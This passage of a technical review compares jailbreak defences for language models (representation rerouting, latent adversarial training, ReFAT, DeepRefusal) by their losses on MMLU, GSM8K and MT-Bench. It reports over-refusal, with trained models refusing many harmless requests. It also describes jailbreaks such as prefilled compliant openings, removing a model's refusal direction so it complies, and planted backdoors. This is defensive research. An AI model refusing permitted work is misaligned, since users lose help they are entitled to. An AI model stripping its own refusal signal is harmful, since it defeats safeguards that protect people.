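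The XSTest scores probably measure the share of prompts that a model handles properly, by answering the safe ones and refusing the unsafe ones. Seven of the eight scores are multiples of 1/450, and Yousefpour and colleagues describe XSTest as 450 requests, so the scores seem to cover the whole set, including the 200 unsafe prompts. If they were plain compliance rates, the original Llama-3 would have answered at least 133 of the unsafe prompts, which is hard to believe of a model that refuses most direct harmful requests. If the scores do measure proper handling, a model could refuse more of the safe questions and make up for it by refusing more of the unsafe ones.

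The retrained RR models refused far fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak requests than the released ones, so the rerouting loss itself does not seem to force as much over-refusal as the released models showed. Much of the difference probably comes from the training data. Yousefpour and colleagues trained their models on data from UltraChat, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which include harmless requests phrased like attacks. Their models had therefore probably been trained on requests much like those in the test, just as the released models had been trained on XSTest.

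### Which data reduce over-refusal

Lu and colleagues changed the training data step by step, which makes the role of the data easier to see. They trained RR models on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and measured refusals on XSTest, OR-Bench and two similar sets, OKTest and PHTest. Their first variant used only single-request harmful examples and is the closest to the original recipe. They then added harmful examples drawn from attacks spread over several turns of conversation. In the third variant they also put harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts from or-bench-80k into the retain set, after filtering out any overlap with the test prompts. Their own method, X-Boundary, adds a loss that pushes the activations for refusals and for such harmless prompts apart. These are the refusal rates for Llama-3, where lower is better:

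| Training | XSTest (%) | OKTest (%) | OR-Bench (%) | PHTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| RR, single-request data | 12.0 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 26.0 |
| RR, multi-turn data added | 23.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 52.0 |
| RR, OR-Bench prompts also retained | 14.0 | 18.0 | 11.7 | 35.3 |
| X-Boundary | 8.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |

Even the mildest version of RR nearly doubled refusals on all four sets. Mistral did worse on XSTest, where its refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 28.8% with the single-request data. Lu and colleagues seem to have left XSTest out of the retain set, so this result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that Mistral over-refuses much more than Llama-3 when XSTest is not in the training data.

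The Llama-3 model that Yousefpour and colleagues retrained refused 14.3% on OR-Bench, far below the 38.5% that Confirm Labs measured on the model Gray Swan released. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two teams used different samples and training runs, and the original Llama-3 refused 8% in one test and 4% in the other. Still, a developer who repeats the recipe may well get a model that refuses less than the released one, so it is risky to treat any single figure as the effect of RR on refusals.

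Adding multi-turn examples roughly doubled refusals again on the four tests, none of which involves an attack. Over the same changes, GSM8K accuracy fell only from 79.1% to 78.5%, so a developer who watched only the arithmetic score would have missed the rise in refusals. Lu and colleagues also tested Llama-3 after every 100 training steps and found that over-refusal kept rising, so it depends on the amount of training as well as the data.

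Adding OR-Bench prompts to the retain set reduced refusals most on OR-Bench itself, most clearly for Qwen2.5-7B. Its refusal rate fell from 34.0% to 6.3% on OR-Bench but only from 20.4% to 18.0% on XSTest, and it rose from 26.0% to 28.3% on OKTest. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because language models wrote the OR-Bench prompts and the new retain examples, while people wrote the XSTest and OKTest questions. With the extra loss, X-Boundary extended the benefit to prompts from another source, lowering Qwen's XSTest refusal rate to 10.4%, compared with 6.0% for the original model.

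There is little sign that over-refusal shrinks as models get larger, at least up to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-14B, RR with multi-turn data raised refusals from 1.3% to 32.0% on OR-Bench and from 4.0% to 64.3% on PHTest. Its XSTest and OKTest rates match, to two decimals, those of a model that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned simply to refuse. This may be a copying error, so the OR-Bench and PHTest figures are safer to use.

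## Latent adversarial training

Unlike representation rerouting, latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the model during training. It attacks the hidden activations instead of the text, and otherwise alternates attack and training steps as in the general objective.

Activations are easier to attack than text. Text consists of separate tokens, so a program searching for a harmful prompt has to try many substitutions. With activations, it can make changes of any size and calculate which direction does the most damage. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that R2D2, which trains on optimised attack text, takes 6,558 times as much computation as plain refusal training, while their version of LAT takes nine times as much. However, many altered activations could not arise from any real prompt, so some of the training may prepare the model for situations that never occur.

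### Two nested optimisations

Suppose we cut a network in two at some layer. Let $f_\theta$ be the part up to the cut, which turns a text $x$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ the part after it, which turns activations into an output. LAT adds a change $\delta$ at the cut. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

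$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\;y_i^{\text{good}}\big)$$

Here $y_i^{\text{good}}$ is the output the developer wants for the text $x_i$, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model is from producing it, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change.

The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches for the worst $\delta$, usually by projected gradient descent. Each round calculates which small change to $\delta$ would raise the loss fastest, makes that change, and shrinks $\delta$ back to the limit if it has grown too large. After several rounds, the outer step keeps $\delta$ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 16 rounds of attack and then four weight updates for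 each batch.

The limit $\epsilon$ matters because an unlimited attack could overwrite everything the model had computed about the prompt, and then no weights could produce a sensible answer. A larger limit presumably makes the model more robust but reduces its abilities more. Casper and colleagues found the size of the change hard to interpret and knew of no principled way to choose it. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of values in each experiment.

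### The untargeted version and its clean performance

Casper and colleagues use an untargeted attack, which tries to make the model wrong in any way. To test whether training against it can repair failures that developers don't know about, they planted trojans (hidden triggers that set off an unwanted response) in an image classifier, a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, and Llama-2-7B-chat. They then compared training on clean data, with latent attacks, with attacks on the input, and with random changes to the activations.

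Casper and colleagues plotted each method's robustness against its clean performance (performance when nobody is attacking) and compared the best combinations each method reached. On images, latent attacks improved this trade-off by 68% more than input attacks did, against types of attack not used in training. On the injury classifier, the advantage was only 1.1%. These figures compare two kinds of adversarial training, so they don't measure how much either one reduced clean performance. The paper shows that reduction only as points on charts.

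The language model experiment is even weaker evidence about ability. It measures clean performance as the loss on held-out examples of good answers, which is how improbable the model finds them. A model could keep a low loss on polite chat replies and get worse at algebra, and the paper includes no benchmark that would detect this. Casper and colleagues also started from an unusual model, a Llama-2 fine-tuned on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples along with the trojans. On one of their two datasets, losses on good and bad answers rose and fell almost together, so the model could hardly forget the bad text without getting worse at the good text. They attribute this to the two kinds of text being very similar.

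### The targeted version

Sheshadri and colleagues made the attack aim at a particular harmful answer. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $y$ that they generated with Zephyr-7B, and a refusal $y_{\text{refusal}}$ that they generated with Llama-2. If $p_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)$ is the probability of an answer when the attack adds $\delta$ to the activations, the inner step chooses $\delta$ to minimise

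$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

and the outer step changes the weights to minimise the same expression with the two answers swapped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}=-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-p_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

The last term is close to zero once the harmful answer is unlikely, and it then barely changes the weights. It is therefore a little like the cut-off in representation rerouting, and may limit the damage to other abilities for the same reason.

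The attack changes activations only at the tokens of the request. For the jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own limit on the size of the change, and also attacked the input embeddings. Any loss of ability they report therefore comes from the combination of refusal training, embedding attacks and latent attacks.

### Scores on Llama-3 and Llama-2

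The table gives the mean and standard error for each version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct over three training runs with different random seeds. The last column covers harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the harmful ones.

| Llama-3-8B | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench, one turn | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8 | 8.39 | 100.0 |
| Refusal training only | 63.9 ± 0.0 | 8.36 ± 0.09 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
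| With embedding and latent attacks | 61.3 ± 0.9 | 8.29 ± 0.13 | 99.8 ± 0.0 |

Plain refusal training did better than latent adversarial training on all three measures. The gap on MT-Bench is smaller than the standard error, and the difference of two requests in a thousand is negligible. The 2.5-point loss on MMLU is more substantial, at almost three standard errors. The standard error is only a rough estimate because it comes from three runs, but the loss is about four times what Zou and colleagues measured on MMLU after representation rerouting.

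But the model also became much harder to attack. When the attacker wrote the opening words of a compliant answer, the original Llama-3 complied with 48.8% of harmful requests, the refusal-trained model with 13.5%, and the LAT model with 6.8%. Untargeted LAT reduced ability less than targeted LAT but more than refusal training alone, and it was much weaker against two of the six attacks.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT mainly lowered the MT-Bench score, which fell from 6.33 to 5.86 ± 0.07, a far larger drop than on Llama-3. The share of harmless requests answered went from 97.6% to 96.2% ± 1.6, which could be chance. On MMLU, the original model scored 46.4% and the version trained with embedding attacks alone scored 44.8%. The LAT model scored higher than that version, so LAT lowered the MMLU score by at most 1.6 points. Refusal training alone kept the MT-Bench score at 6.32, but the standard error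 was 0.45, so this is weak evidence that it did less harm than LAT.

### Two ways to protect ordinary behaviour

The Llama-2 and Llama-3 experiments also differ in how they use the retain set. Sheshadri and colleagues used UltraChat for both, but alternated LAT with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-2 and added the KL penalty on Llama-3. The penalty is the retain term of the general objective. For a harmless prompt $x$ and its reply $y$, the fine-tuning loss is

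$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}}=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x) $$

They apply neither term under attack. They explain that the KL penalty gives better results because fine-tuning works poorly when the dataset is poor compared with the model. A model that already gives better answers than those in UltraChat learns to give worse ones.

Two other differences between the KL penalty and the fine-tuning loss probably help. The fine-tuning loss is above zero even for the original model, so it changes the weights whether or not the attack training has done any harm. The KL penalty starts at zero and acts only once the model has drifted. It also compares the probabilities of every possible next token, while fine-tuning uses only the token that comes next in the dataset. With the KL penalty, each harmless example therefore gives much more information about the original model's behavior.

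Sheshadri and colleagues report no comparison of the two on the same model, and the Llama-2 and Llama-3 results can't substitute for one. *MIXAT* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports one on Zephyr-7B. It also has results for two LAT versions of Llama-3. One is labelled "HF", which suggests that it is the model Sheshadri and colleagues released on Hugging Face. ARC-Easy is the easier half of a school science test. The harder half, ARC-Challenge, is on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

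| Model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 100) | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 81.0 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 61.4 | 98.8 |
| LAT, KL penalty | 50.3 | 34.5 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 93.2 |
| LAT, fine-tuning | 31.7 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 54.4 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 79.1 | 49.1 | 60.8 | 73.3 | 98.0 |
| LAT, apparently as released | 73.1 | 42.7 | 58.3 | 67.3 | 63.6 |
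| LAT, retrained with KL penalty | 57.9 | 33.5 | 55.9 | 72.2 | 84.4 |

The KL penalty clearly preserved more of Zephyr's abilities than fine-tuning did. With fine-tuning, the model did no better than guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. However, the fine-tuned version was harder to attack. At least one of the attacks succeeded on 52.5% of harmful requests, against 97.5% for the version with the KL penalty. Some of the fine-tuned version's greater loss of ability may have come from pushing robustness further.

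Even with the KL penalty, Zephyr lost 31 points on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, though it lost less than a point on MMLU and gained slightly on MT-Bench. It seems unlikely that the model forgot so much school science but kept its knowledge of the 57 exam subjects in MMLU. Common evaluation software scores ARC by the probability of each full answer and MMLU by the probability of the answer's letter. If *MIXAT* used that software, training that changed how the model starts its replies could have greatly lowered the ARC score without affecting the MMLU score. The drop would still be a side effect of the training, but not a loss of scientific knowledge.

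The model that seems to be the released one lost 2.5 points on MMLU, the same drop Sheshadri and colleagues reported. It also lost about six points on each ARC test and answered only 63.6% of the XSTest questions, so its near-perfect compliance with the GPT-4 requests did not carry over to sensitive-sounding questions that other people wrote. Its MT-Bench score fell by six points out of 100, rather than one. Refusals may explain part of that drop, since the retrained version refused less and lost only about one point.

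### Side effects of removing backdoors and knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to remove backdoors (also called trojans) from five language models. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. Adding LAT to DPO made the removal far more effective, and they report that it lowered MMLU by less than one point. That is about right for nine of their ten comparisons, where the drop was 0.5 to 1.0 points, but in the tenth MMLU was 44.1% with LAT and 46.4% without. Each result comes from a single model, so we can't tell whether the larger drop was a bad run or a risk of the method.

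The loss was larger when they made Llama-2 forget the Harry Potter books. MMLU fell from 46.7% to 45.6% ± 0.3 with their baseline method and to 43.9% ± 0.6 with LAT added. Almost nothing in MMLU depends on knowing the books, so the drop is very probably accidental damage to other abilities.

Their last experiment removed hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking from Zephyr-7B. It is the only one that includes a capability test besides MMLU and MT-Bench. That test, AGIEval, consists of questions from exams for people, such as university entrance and law school admission tests, so it requires more reasoning than most of MMLU. The original model scored 39.5%. Unlearning with RMU, which steers activations in a random direction, lowered the score to 35.8%. Adding LAT lowered it by another 2.1 points, to 33.7%, but lowered MMLU by only 1.2 points. With gradient ascent, another unlearning method,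 the AGIEval score was higher with LAT (32.1%) than without it (30.2%).

Each test used 1,000 questions, so a two-point gap could be chance, and the gap runs in opposite directions for the two methods. The total drop of almost six points under RMU and LAT is more convincing. But Sheshadri and colleagues did not run AGIEval on the jailbreak-resistant models, so we don't know whether those lost as much.

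### Arithmetic, code and other tasks in later tests

Neither Casper and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues report a separate test of mathematics, programming, tool use, other languages or long inputs. The few coding and maths questions in MT-Bench are averaged into its overall score. Sheshadri and colleagues did ask questions in Spanish of the models that had unlearned Harry Potter, but only to see whether the forgetting carried over. They also used very long prompts, but as an attack. All their models have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

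Researchers proposing newer defences have since used targeted LAT as a baseline and run some of these tests, especially on arithmetic. The most striking results are in *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Llama-3-8B before | after LAT | Llama-2-7B before | after LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 63.0 | 61.3 | 46.4 | 43.8 |
| GSM8K (%) | 75.4 | 45.8 | 24.4 | 7.7 |
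| MT-Bench | 7.94 | 7.63 | 6.32 | 1.89 |
| Harmless requests answered (%) | 99 | 92 | 78 | 13 |

Llama-3's score fell by 1.7 points on MMLU and by almost 30 on GSM8K. The GSM8K drop would mean about 390 fewer problems solved on the official test split. Refusals are unlikely to be the main reason, because the model would have scored around 70% if it had refused arithmetic problems as often as other harmless requests. The rest of the drop could come from lost skill or from a habit of answering without working through the steps. Le and colleagues do not report examining the wrong answers.

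The Llama-2 result is weak evidence about arithmetic, because the model Le and colleagues tested refused most harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama-2 model answered 96% of harmless requests and scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, so Le and colleagues either tested a different model or prompted it differently. Le and colleagues do not say whether they used the released models.

Other results suggest that such a large loss is avoidable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, ran their own targeted LAT training on three models. The average score on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and TruthfulQA fell from 63.9% to 61.9% on Llama-3, from 58.1% to 56.8% on Mistral-7B and from 79.4% to 75.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. A 30-point fall on GSM8K is very unlikely for Llama-3, because the other two scores would have had to rise by almost 24 points combined. But on Qwen,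 one test could have fallen by 13 points if the other two scores didn't change.

Merzouk and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the paper by Le and colleagues, stopped LAT once scores on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA began to fall, accepting a model that was easier to attack than the one Sheshadri and colleagues described. How much arithmetic ability a LAT model keeps therefore seems to depend a good deal on how long and how hard the developer trains it. All these researchers were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to tune LAT carefully, and their figures may be worse than a careful developer would get.

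Factual recall changed little in the one test of it. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words. Llama-3 scored 52.4 before training, 51.6 after targeted LAT and 51.1 after untargeted LAT.

The same model refused far more harmless requests. Yi and colleagues found that its refusal rate on 130 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from OR-Bench rose from 10.0% to 44.6% with targeted LAT and to 37.2% with untargeted LAT. Chen and colleagues measured a similar rise on Llama-3, from 10.0% to 38.4%, but a smaller one on Mistral, from 1.2% to 4.7%. Merzouk and colleagues used a harder selection of OR-Bench prompts, of which the original Qwen3-8B already refused 53%. After LAT it refused 99%, even though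 they had stopped training at a point chosen to protect its benchmark scores.

Results for the released models are scarcer. *MIXAT* reports some, and the researchers who developed refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) re-tested the models, but most of the other later numbers come from retrained versions or from models whose origin is unclear. None of these later papers separately tests programming, tool use, other languages or long inputs, and a search for coding results on LAT models found none.

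## Adversarial training on the refusal direction, and a comparison of methods

LAT uses most of its computation to search for the most damaging change to a model's activations. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* that developers can skip this search, because successful jailbreaks mostly push the activations in the same direction, which developers can find by averaging activations. They compared their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), with four other defences on Llama-3-8B. This is the most direct comparison of these methods on one base model.

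### The refusal direction

The idea comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran a model on harmful and harmless requests and recorded its activations just before it began to answer. If $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ on the last token of request $x$, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

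$$r^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}h^{(l)}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}h^{(l)}(x)$$

Adding this vector to the model's activations on a harmless request tends to make the model refuse, and removing it from the activations on a harmful request tends to make the model comply.

Yu and colleagues then studied how jailbreaks affect this direction in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. For four kinds of attack, they compared the models' activations on harmful requests before and after the attacker rewrote the requests. The average shift was roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the activations along this direction to their usual value for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

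The ReFAT paper also claims that removing the direction comes close to the worst change an attacker could make. As evidence, it ranks the directions against 99 random vectors of the same length, and those from the last few layers were among the most damaging. This is a weak comparison because activations have thousands of dimensions and few random vectors will have much to do with refusal. The ranking therefore can't tell us how ReFAT's attack compares with the optimised ones in LAT.

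### How ReFAT trains a model

Every four training steps, ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests, since the direction moves as the weights change. It then removes the direction from the activations of harmful requests with probability $p$, which Yu and colleagues set to 0.5, and trains the model to refuse whether or not the direction is there. If $H(x)$ stands for the activations at all layers and $H(x)-R$ for the same activations without the refusal direction, the loss is

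$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}(\theta)=&-p\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x,\,H(x)-R)\big]\\&-(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x,\,H(x))\big]\\&-\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain set}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,\,H(x))\big]\end{aligned}$$

The method removes the refusal direction from the model's activations only during training, only on harmful requests, and only in the last three quarters of the layers.

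The retain set has 5,000 UltraChat conversations and 150 XSTest questions with answers from Llama-3-8B. The retain term is ordinary fine-tuning on those answers, not the KL penalty that worked better for LAT.

ReFAT takes little compute because it doesn't use gradient descent to find attacks. A forward pass computes a model's output, and a backward pass computes the gradients used to adjust the weights or the attack. LAT needs 11 of each per weight update. ReFAT needs one of each, plus the forward passes for the averages. The averages use 64 requests every four updates, or 16 per update, which is half a batch of 32 and so adds half a forward pass. ReFAT therefore uses 2.5 passes per update, about a tenth of LAT's 22. Yu and colleagues also say ReFAT takes 1,700 times less compute than R2D2, which needs 2,566 forward and six backward passes. That ratio counts only forward passes, and it is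 nearer 1,000 if we count both.

### Five defences on the same base models

The table gives all their capability results. Refusal training uses the same data as ReFAT but never removes the refusal direction. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) attacks the numerical embedding of the text. The XSTest column shows the share of safe questions answered, and the last column shows the average success rate of their four text-based attacks.

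| Model and training | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) | XSTest (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 7.24 | 65.9 | 97.2 | 16.6 |
| Refusal training | 6.85 | 65.0 | 96.4 | 16.5 |
| R2D2 | 6.66 | 64.4 | 90.2 | 12.4 |
| CAT | 6.94 | 65.0 | 96.6 | 9.2 |
| LAT | 6.54 | 63.8 | 98.0 | 9.0 |
| ReFAT | 6.98 | 65.2 | 97.6 | 7.8 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 7.02 | 58.9 | 92.4 | 70.9 |
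| Refusal training | 6.70 | 58.2 | 88.4 | 41.6 |
| R2D2 | 6.97 | 57.2 | 80.0 | 27.2 |
| CAT | 6.85 | 57.6 | 83.6 | 27.0 |
| ReFAT | 6.94 | 58.2 | 88.4 | 18.4 |
| Gemma-7B, original | 6.60 | 52.0 | 89.2 | 34.8 |
| Refusal training | 6.46 | 52.4 | 88.4 | 26.5 |
| CAT | 6.50 | 50.9 | 87.9 | 12.0 |
| ReFAT | 6.53 | 52.4 | 88.7 | 9.2 |

Yu and colleagues call the effect on general capability "overall negligible", which seems fair for ReFAT on these tests. Its MT-Bench score fell by 0.07 to 0.26, and its MMLU score moved by less than a point on each model. ReFAT also has a large advantage against an attacker who removes the refusal direction directly. That attack succeeded on 10.4% of harmful requests to the ReFAT version of Llama-3, compared with 45.0% for LAT and 53.3% for the original model. But ReFAT trains on this attack, and its lead over LAT and CAT on the text attacks is small.

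On Llama-3, every defence lowered both the MT-Bench and MMLU scores, and MT-Bench fell further. The five retrained models lost 4% to 10% of the original MT-Bench score but only 1% to 3% of the MMLU score. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU can miss damage to a model's writing.

MT-Bench is also noisier. Sheshadri and colleagues found standard errors of about 0.1 between training runs on their one-turn version, and Yu and colleagues report only one score per model. The gaps between ReFAT, CAT and plain refusal training (6.98, 6.94 and 6.85) are therefore too small to support a ranking. The larger losses of R2D2 and LAT are more likely to be real.

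Plain refusal training has no adversarial component, yet it scored below both ReFAT and CAT on MT-Bench for all three models. So most of ReFAT's small loss probably comes from the fine-tuning these methods share, perhaps from the UltraChat answers, and removing the refusal direction seems to add little or nothing to that loss.

The other methods rank less consistently across models. On MT-Bench, R2D2 came second to last on Llama-3 but first among the defended models on Mistral, where it also had the lowest MMLU score and refused the most safe questions. Refusals explain little of the MMLU loss. Yu and colleagues found that no model refused more than 15 of 5,700 MMLU questions. The R2D2 version of Llama-3 refused 14, which would account for only about a quarter of a point of its 1.5-point loss.

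### Tuning on MMLU and the borrowed LAT model

Yu and colleagues chose ReFAT's settings in preliminary experiments on small subsets of HarmBench and MMLU, trying four values of $p$ and four choices of layers. They were therefore partly selecting for a steady MMLU score. They kept the published settings for CAT and R2D2 after finding that slight changes often made those models much worse. A developer who tuned every method equally might see a smaller gap between them.

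The XSTest column should be trusted less than the other two. Yu and colleagues included 150 XSTest questions in the training data for all their own models. They tested on the other 100, which is better than reusing the training questions, but the two sets are very similar.

Yu and colleagues lacked the resources to train LAT, so the LAT row uses the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. That model was trained on different data with a KL penalty, and it was not tuned for this comparison. It lost 2.1 points on MMLU, close to the 2.5 that Sheshadri and colleagues reported. It lost 0.70 points on MT-Bench, far more than the 0.10 they measured, perhaps because Yu and colleagues used a different grader, the open model Prometheus, and the two-turn version of the benchmark.

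According to the table, that LAT model answers 98.0% of safe XSTest questions, slightly more than the original Llama-3. Other teams got much lower scores. *MIXAT* gives 63.6% for what seems to be the same model. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found 60% on 50 questions, and Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, found 20.8% on all 250. Yu and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three classifiers built to detect harmful output, which may be poor at detecting polite refusals of harmless questions. If so, the table's XSTest scores for the other models may also be too high.

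Yu and colleagues ran no other capability tests on the trained models, so the table has no separate results for arithmetic, programming, tool use, other languages or long inputs. All the models in the table have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Later tests of ReFAT

Muhamed and colleagues tested ReFAT on six models in a paper proposing a rival defence. They used a publicly released checkpoint for Llama-3 and trained the other five themselves, trying three to five settings for each.

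| Model | MMLU before | after ReFAT | MT-Bench before | after ReFAT | XSTest before | after ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.1 | 67.2 | 7.89 | 7.37 | 94.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 7.51 | 6.58 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6 | 77.4 | 6.78 | 6.12 | 94.8 | 97.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.3 | 70.4 | 7.92 | 6.60 | 98.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.4 | 73.4 | 8.35 | 7.32 | 80.4 | 77.6 |
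| GLM-4-9B | 70.3 | 69.2 | 7.78 | 2.84 | 96.8 | 95.6 |

MMLU scores changed by about a point at most, while MT-Bench scores fell on every model. GLM-4's MT-Bench score fell by almost five points, although the model still answered 95.6% of the XSTest questions. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the drop, and the answers themselves must have become much worse. Llama-3's score fell less, and refusals could account for part of that drop because the model refused many more harmless questions.

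In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got almost the opposite result when they retrained eight models with ReFAT, using its published settings and three random seeds. Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score stayed at 78.2%, and its shares of coherent and relevant answers barely changed. But the model did not become safer, as its average harm score over five attacks rose from 0.50 to 0.70. Training that fails to make a model robust can easily leave its abilities intact, so this result is poor evidence that a model can become robust without losing abilities.

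Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its reported results. So the small losses in ability that Yu and colleagues report may depend on details other teams have not managed to copy. Each of these later teams was also promoting its own defence.

### A successor with an arithmetic test

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor called DeepRefusal. It computes the refusal direction once, before training, then removes it at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. It also trains the model to refuse after the opening words of a harmful answer. Unlike Yu and colleagues, Xie, Zhang and colleagues tested their model on GSM8K.

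| Llama-3-8B | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8 | 75.4 | 6.89 |
| Refusal training | 63.8 | 70.5 | 6.27 |
| LAT | 61.9 | 60.4 | 6.52 |
| DeepRefusal | 63.6 | 72.4 | 5.94 |

DeepRefusal lost three points on arithmetic and almost one point on MT-Bench, while its MMLU score barely changed. Plain refusal training again accounts for much of this loss, since it reduced arithmetic scores more than DeepRefusal did. The LAT model lost 15 points on GSM8K, about half the loss Le and colleagues measured.

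The same paper reports that the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 scores only 42.8% on GSM8K, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the model writing nonsense. The figure is probably a copying error, because the model's reported MMLU and GSM8K scores both match those of the circuit-breaker version of Mistral to two decimals, and Zou and colleagues measured 78.5% on GSM8K for the Llama-3 version.

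Removing the refusal direction more often made DeepRefusal refuse more harmless requests. On a mixed set from XSTest and OR-Bench, the model refused 20.0% of requests with no removal, 28.5% at the chosen removal probability of 0.5, and 49.5% when the direction was always removed. This is probably because a model that has to refuse without its main signal of harm must rely on weaker signals, which harmless requests may share.

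Coalson and Hong also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. DeepRefusal left the model's average on six short-answer tests at 68.4% but lowered its MT-Bench score from 7.0 to 6.0. Coalson and Hong's own method, which removes several refusal directions in turn, kept both scores (68.0% and 7.1). It uses a KL penalty, with harmless answers written by the model itself, so the choice of retain data and penalty may affect ability more than the amount of refusal signal removed during training.

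MT-Bench is sometimes less sensitive than short-answer tests. When Coalson and Hong gave Gemma-2-9B a form of refusal training, the model's short-answer average fell from 67.5% to 51.4%, while its MT-Bench score stayed at 6.8.

### Does the direction overlap with ordinary abilities?

Yu and colleagues found early signs that the model uses the refusal direction for more than refusing, or at least that removing it needs care. When they set the activations along this direction to zero, the model became significantly worse. In Llama-3-8B, activations on harmless requests aren't near zero along this direction, so later layers rarely receive that value. For their attack experiments, they therefore replaced the removed part with its average over harmless requests. They left this correction out of ReFAT's training because it slowed training and hardly improved the result.

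A milder intervention does little damage on standard tests. Resetting the direction to its usual value for harmful requests changed MMLU scores by less than a point on all three of their models. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) removed the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Scores on 1,000 MMLU questions rose slightly in four of them, and the largest fall was 2.1 points, on Qwen3-32B. Removing a random direction had similarly small effects.

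Removing the refusal direction appears to do more damage on harder tests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) removed it from four reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and tested them on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and difficult reasoning puzzles (BBEH Mini). With two exceptions, scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. The paper suggests that the direction is partly entangled with general ability. A small disturbance also has more chances to cause a mistake in a long solution than in a single MMLU answer.

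*CRaFT* (2026) reports the most extreme result, in which steering the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 along the refusal direction reduced its MMLU and GSM8K scores to zero. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. The zero scores reflect the strength of the intervention and the size of the model more than lost knowledge.

Coalson and Hong usually find refusal directions by optimisation. When they used the difference of averages instead on Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on the six short-answer tests dropped by 5.1%, possibly because the averages also pick up ordinary concepts that happen to differ between the two sets of requests. Researchers disagree about whether refusal has a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that different kinds of refusal have geometrically distinct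 directions, although steering along any of them gives nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

These experiments change a model while it works on ordinary tasks, and ReFAT does not. A ReFAT model keeps its refusal direction when it solves a maths problem, so the losses do not directly carry over to it. But ReFAT training has to build refusal out of other features, and if ordinary reasoning also uses those features, it may suffer. Nobody has yet run AIME or a similar test on a ReFAT model.

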